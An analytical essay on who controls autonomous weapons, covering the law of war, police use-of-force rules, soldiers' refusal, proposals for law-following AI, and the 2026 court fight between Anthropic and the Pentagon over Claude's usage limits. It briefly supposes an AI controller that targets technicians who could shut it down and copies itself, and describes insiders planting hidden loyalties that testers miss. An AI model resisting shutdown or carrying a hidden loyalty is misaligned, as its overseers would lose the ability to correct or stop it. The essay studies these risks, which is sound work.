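A launch switch that only a person can operate is a safeguard only if that person wants to prevent unlawful attacks, and much the same is true of accurate target recognition. Suppose engineers have solved most of the technical problems, so the drone over the country road reliably distinguishes soldiers from herdsmen, notices raised hands and recognises a medic's armband. Its controller is whoever sets its targets and limits and can start or stop it. When the drone passes to a new controller, only its settings change.

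### States at war

When a state with working military courts and legal advisers controls the drone, the law of war applies, and a commander sets the target profile within limits that lawyers have reviewed. The commander wants to spare the people the law protects, so a drone that recognizes them better will kill fewer herdsmen. The drone can also help a court afterwards by recording what its camera saw and which profile the commander loaded.

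Courts and lawyers do not guarantee restraint. In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Officers concealed the killings for more than a year, and courts-martial convicted only Lieutenant William Calley. Law-abiding states also disagree about whom they may attack. An army that follows the American reading of the law might set the drone to attack the rebels' bookkeeper, while one that follows the ICRC's reading would not.

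A state that orders unlawful attacks has the same duties under the law of war as any other state, but ignores them. Its officers might set the target profile to every man of military age in a rebel town. Software that finds red crosses so that the drone can avoid hospitals can also find hospitals to bomb. A technician might only have to reverse one rule to make the drone kill soldiers who surrender, and the better the drone recognises raised hands, the fewer of those soldiers would survive.

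In a state whose government orders massacres, the main internal obstacle is officers who refuse to carry them out. Outsiders can withhold parts, impose sanctions or threaten to prosecute, and the threat of prosecution may matter to leaders who expect to lose power one day. The state would also owe reparation, but such a government is unlikely to pay it.

### A ruler and a protest

Now suppose there is no war, and a ruler wants to use the drones on a large crowd of demonstrators in his capital. The law of war does not apply, because it requires an armed conflict. The 1977 treaty on civil wars, Additional Protocol II, excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that a conflict inside a country requires protracted violence involving organised armed groups. The ruler would not meet that test by announcing that he is at war with the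 protesters.

Outside armed conflict there are no combatants, and the human rights rules on police use of force apply. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) summarise them. Police may use firearms only against a grave threat, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if less extreme means are not enough. They may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should ordinarily identify themselves and give a warning first.

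These rules make the drone's main skill almost useless. In war, the soldier on the road is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's army, but under police rules no one is a target for belonging to a group. Officers who saw a man walking into a village with a rifle would have to find out what he was doing and, if necessary, arrest him, which the drone cannot do.

The formula used earlier for the village gives the same answer. In a peaceful crowd, the share of lawful targets, *p*, is zero, so every person a drone flags as an enemy fighter is wrongly flagged, however good the classifier is.

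Police can sometimes lawfully kill with a machine. In Dallas in 2016, police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. But the police, who had been negotiating with him, decided whom to kill and when. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against assemblies.

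A new treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the ruler's use of drones against the crowd in the capital. According to A News, the experts who will work on an instrument until 2028 are to address how the law of war applies to such weapons, alongside other possible measures. If the agreement is limited to armed conflict, the crowd would have only the protection it already has under human rights law. That protection depends on independent courts, or on police and soldiers who refuse to take part.

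### Controllers outside the state

In a civil war, the law of war binds the rebels as well as the government, although national law still treats the rebels' attacks as crimes. Some rebel groups want to obey the law of war. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that works with armed groups, has persuaded dozens of them to renounce anti-personnel mines. Such a group could use the drone to attack government soldiers, whose uniforms make them easy to recognise, and avoid hitting villagers. A group that wants to drive out another ethnic group would set the drone to look for different targets.

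Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article, cites a UN panel's finding that parties to Sudan's civil war have used AI to help with targeting, sometimes contributing to attacks on civilians. It recommends controlling exports and monitoring how buyers use the technology. Export controls work better for missiles than for small drones, which people can build from commercial parts. Criminal gangs that are not fighting an armed conflict fall under ordinary criminal law, but they can build drones the same way.

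An intruder who takes over the drone may be a criminal, a terrorist or an enemy army. In a war between states, an enemy army's attack may be lawful, because the law allows armies to use captured weapons and the soldiers who own the drone are lawful targets for their enemies. What the intruder can do depends on which controls he has reached. If he can launch the drone but not change its target profile, he can attack only the kinds of target in the profile. A drone that attacks only one type of radar, for example, is of little use for killing protesters. If he can change the profile, accurate recognition helps him hit the targets he chooses. The owner's best defences are software that rejects unsigned changes and launch equipment that nobody can operate remotely.

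If the controller were an AI system pursuing aims that no human gave it, it would have no duties under the law of war and no career or liberty to lose. It might set the target profile itself, and reliable recognition would help it find anyone who stood in its way, such as the technicians who could shut it down.

Nobody has shown that such a system has ever controlled weapons. If one did, switching off a single computer might not always stop it. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic, an American AI company, published in October 2026. Courts can act against the people who built or deployed the system. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate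 safeguards. Such lawsuits may make developers more careful, but they would not stop a drone already in flight.

| Controller | Law that applies | Who sets the target profile | What accurate recognition achieves | What can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding state | Law of war | Commanders, with legal advice | Fewer protected people die | Courts, lawyers, the press |
| State that orders unlawful attacks | Law of war, which it ignores | Officials who want the victims dead | Fewer intended victims escape | Officers who refuse, suppliers, sanctions, later prosecution |
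| Ruler outside armed conflict | Human rights law on police force | The ruler's security service | The ruler can kill chosen opponents in a crowd | Independent courts, police and soldiers who refuse |
| Armed group | Law of war and national criminal law | The group's leaders | Depends on whom they want to attack | Discipline within the group, control of supplies |
| Intruder | Depends on who the intruder is | The intruder, if he can change the settings | Depends on his aims | Secure software, manual launch equipment |
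| AI system acting for nobody | No duties for the system; duties for the people behind it | Possibly the system | The system can find whoever obstructs it | Keeping weapons out of its reach |

### Recognition without restraint

The table follows from how the drone works. Engineers can make the classifier's labels more accurate without making the rule about whom to attack more humane. Recognition therefore limits the use of force only if the controller wants it limited.

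Killers have used accurate identification before. In Rwanda, identity cards stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, a practice Belgian colonial officials introduced in the 1930s. During the 1994 genocide, militiamen at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi to kill. More reliable cards would not have protected the Tutsi, because they were the people the militiamen were looking for.

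Software can attempt the same sorting from a picture. In December 2020, the *Washington Post* reported on a 2018 Huawei document describing a test of face-recognition software that could alert the police when it detected a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority in China. Huawei replied that this was only a test. A person's politics does not show in their face, but a government can load photographs of party members or of people who attended a recent march. Errors would not necessarily trouble the government, because a ruler who wants to frighten an ethnic group loses little if his drones also kill some of the group's neighbours.

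Accuracy can still reduce the number of deaths under a bad ruler, because one who would otherwise shell a whole district might kill forty people instead of four thousand. But accuracy can also make possible killings that would have been too risky before. Suppose a ruler wants forty organisers dead, and the only way to reach them is to fire machine guns into a crowd of 10,000. He may decide against it because his own officers have relatives in the crowd and might turn on him. With drones that pick out the forty, he can go ahead, and better recognition then leads to forty deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

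#### Slaughterbots

The best-known version of this fear is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2017. In the film, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that carries face-recognition software and a few grams of explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. The drones work very well, and better target recognition would have made the attacks worse.

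Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that the film was misleading. He argued that defences such as jamming and nets exist, and that governments have no reason to mass-produce such drones and let terrorists have them. Russell and three colleagues answered that defences against large swarms were not good enough to rely on. The war in Ukraine has since partly supported both the film and Scharre, because both armies use cheap small drones in enormous numbers and defend themselves with jammers and nets. But soldiers are much easier to protect in this way than students walking to a lecture. It is less certain how well a tiny drone could find a particular face in a moving crowd.

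The film is also right that it might be hard to find out who sent such drones, whereas a police force that fires on a crowd has hundreds of witnesses in its own ranks.

### Soldiers who refuse

Those ranks can also stop an attack. The law requires a soldier to refuse an order to kill prisoners. Israeli courts gave the best-known statement of this duty after the massacre at Kafr Qasim, an Arab village in Israel. On 29 October 1956, an army commander moved the evening curfew earlier, and the border police were ordered to shoot anyone outside. Villagers working in the fields could not have known of the change, and at Kafr Qasim police shot nearly fifty people as they came home. In other villages under the same orders, some officers let people through. A military court later held that a soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one over which a "black flag" flies. It convicted eight of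 the men, all of whom were free again within a few years.

The same order led to a massacre in one village and almost no killings in others, because different officers carried it out. If the border police had been copies of one program, every village would have had the same result.

Refusal to follow orders is an unreliable check. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion at Józefów in Poland told his nearly 500 men to shoot the town's Jews, but allowed the older ones to opt out. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen did so at first, though others dropped out later. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Refusing was much more dangerous at Srebrenica in 1995, where Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, said his commanders had threatened to shoot him along with the prisoners. By his own estimate, he killed about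 seventy men.

A senior commander's refusal may not be enough either. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown, which killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Refusal worked better in Moscow in August 1991, when officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup. The coup collapsed within days. The plotters had few other units they could trust to do the job, while the Chinese leadership had many.

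These are famous cases, so they cannot show how often soldiers refuse. Most refusals probably leave no record, because an officer pretends to be lost, falsely reports that the road is blocked, or aims high. A ruler who remembers such episodes may also never give the order. Autonomous drones remove much of his uncertainty about whether an order will be obeyed. He still needs people to fuel and arm them, but a mechanic who loads a drone doesn't know whom it will later kill.

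Automation removes soldiers who would commit atrocities on their own initiative, as well as those who would refuse orders to commit them. Arkin argued that a robot would not attack civilians out of fear or revenge. The conduct of a perfectly obedient weapon depends more on what its controller wants than a soldier's does. This reduces atrocities under a decent commander, but it also means a murderous ruler no longer has to worry about mutiny.

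### Machines that refuse

If soldiers' refusal is worth keeping, engineers could try to build something like it into the machine. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for order otherwise. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" because they would loyally commit crimes for their masters. Conscience or fear of prison may keep a human official from breaking the law, but an AI agent has neither reason to hold back unless its designers give it one. O'Keefe and his co-authors think the law could impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights, and they consider such duties most urgent for agents that exercise state power.

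Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar reach a similar proposal from a different concern. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that people who seize or keep power illegally have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could replace those others. They describe three routes:

- A head of state could have military AI systems built to be openly loyal to him instead of to the law.
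- An insider at a developer could plant a secret loyalty that testers miss, and the systems would act on it later.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

They recommend that military AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole control of the most powerful systems.

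A drone's software could refuse to fire inside the country's own borders unless officials from two branches of government had entered their keys. That rule requires no judgement about law, and it would hinder a ruler who wanted to attack protesters. A language model at a headquarters could read an order and refuse to pass it on. Language models have refused most requests that openly violated the law of war, but a careful ruler would word his orders to look lawful.

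#### Who defines the law

A machine that follows the law also follows bad laws. In 1935, the German government took away the rights of Jewish citizens by statute, and an official who followed the law would have helped enforce it. A ruler facing protests could declare a state of emergency and decree that anyone on the street after dark is a terrorist. Designers could make human rights treaties override national law, but few governments would buy a weapon that put a foreign lawyer's reading of a treaty above the rulings of their own courts.

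The Israeli court's approach to soldiers could avoid part of this problem. The court required soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, but not to settle disputed points of law. A machine could likewise refuse to shoot prisoners, which the law of war and the laws of most countries forbid, and leave its commander to decide whether the rebels' bookkeeper is a lawful target.

#### Who can alter the system

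A drone's owner can replace its software more easily than an army can change a soldier's conscience. Researchers with direct access to language models have repeatedly removed the models' tendency to refuse with a modest amount of extra training. An army that owns its drones and employs good engineers could probably do the same. Built-in refusal would therefore protect much better against people who control the drones only briefly, such as an intruder or a general in the first hours of a coup, than against a government with years to prepare.

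Blycha and colleagues argue that the organisation deploying an AI agent should not be the only one setting its limits. Under their proposal, an independent registry would tie each agent to an identifiable person or organisation. Software would check the agent's actions against legal rules as it worked, and the agent could lose its authority if it broke them. This would make it harder to change the agent's limits quietly. But an army would be reluctant to let an outside registry disable its weapons during a war, and a ruler who has already taken over the courts could take over the registry too.

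#### Whether commanders would accept it

A commander has reason to dislike a weapon that may refuse to fire. It could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, and the enemy could learn to trigger a refusal by displaying false red crosses. His own soldiers might die as a result. But armies already arm lieutenants who can refuse orders, and require them to refuse some.

The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on the weapon. If a drone wrongly declines to attack the man on the road, the army misses one chance to attack and can send a patrol. If a ship's gun declines to shoot at an incoming missile, the crew may die within seconds. Requiring refusal therefore makes more sense for weapons that seek out people than for those that only stop missiles. In either case, refusal should mean only that the weapon holds its fire. If a machine could also act against a commander whose orders it judged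 unlawful, its mistakes would create the danger described above, an armed system that no human controls.

### The supplier as a partial controller

A software company can also limit how its customers use its product. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court over such limits on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the defence department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

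#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic made two different arguments. In emails to the department, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could eventually stop applying as models improve. In an essay of January 2026, he called for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This concern is about who controls the AI, and it would grow as models became more reliable.

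Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

#### The Pentagon's case

The department's best argument rests on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the federal appeals court in Washington. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a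 vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, raised a practical worry too. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. According to his later account, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. If that account is correct, officers could have had to call Anthropic during an attack.

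The department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who decides how Claude is used than about a planned weapon. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

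#### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. In March, Hegseth formally designated it as one under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the first law did not apply to the company, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. But she stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

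On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

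The two courts also described Anthropic's power differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the military has it. Its usage policy was only a contractual promise, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court was more concerned with training, which happens before delivery. Both descriptions can be true, because a supplier can shape a model before handing it over and can decline to provide the next one, but may have no control over what a customer does in between.

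#### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse expected that it would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

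Michael has not softened his position. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which says Anthropic had allowed weapons development and set only the two restrictions. RedState is a conservative outlet and called the ruling a significant win for the administration. Freedom Bunker also cites a report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

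A single supplier is a weak check on a bad controller. It can make a weapon harder to build, but a government with other vendors can buy from them instead. If all the leading companies held to the same limits, the check would be much stronger, but so would the democratic objection to it. People who trust the government will see a few executives overruling the voters, while those who fear it will see one of the few groups outside the army that could still refuse to help.

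The appeals court's reasoning could also make it harder to build refusal into military AI. Suppose a company trained a model to refuse only plainly unlawful orders, the standard the Israeli court applied to soldiers. The Pentagon says it wants Claude only for lawful uses, so in principle it would lose nothing. But it would have to trust the company's idea of what is plainly unlawful, and might again fear that a weapon would fail to engage. If the ruling stands, a supplier would be safer agreeing on such refusals with the Pentagon beforehand than building them in on its own.
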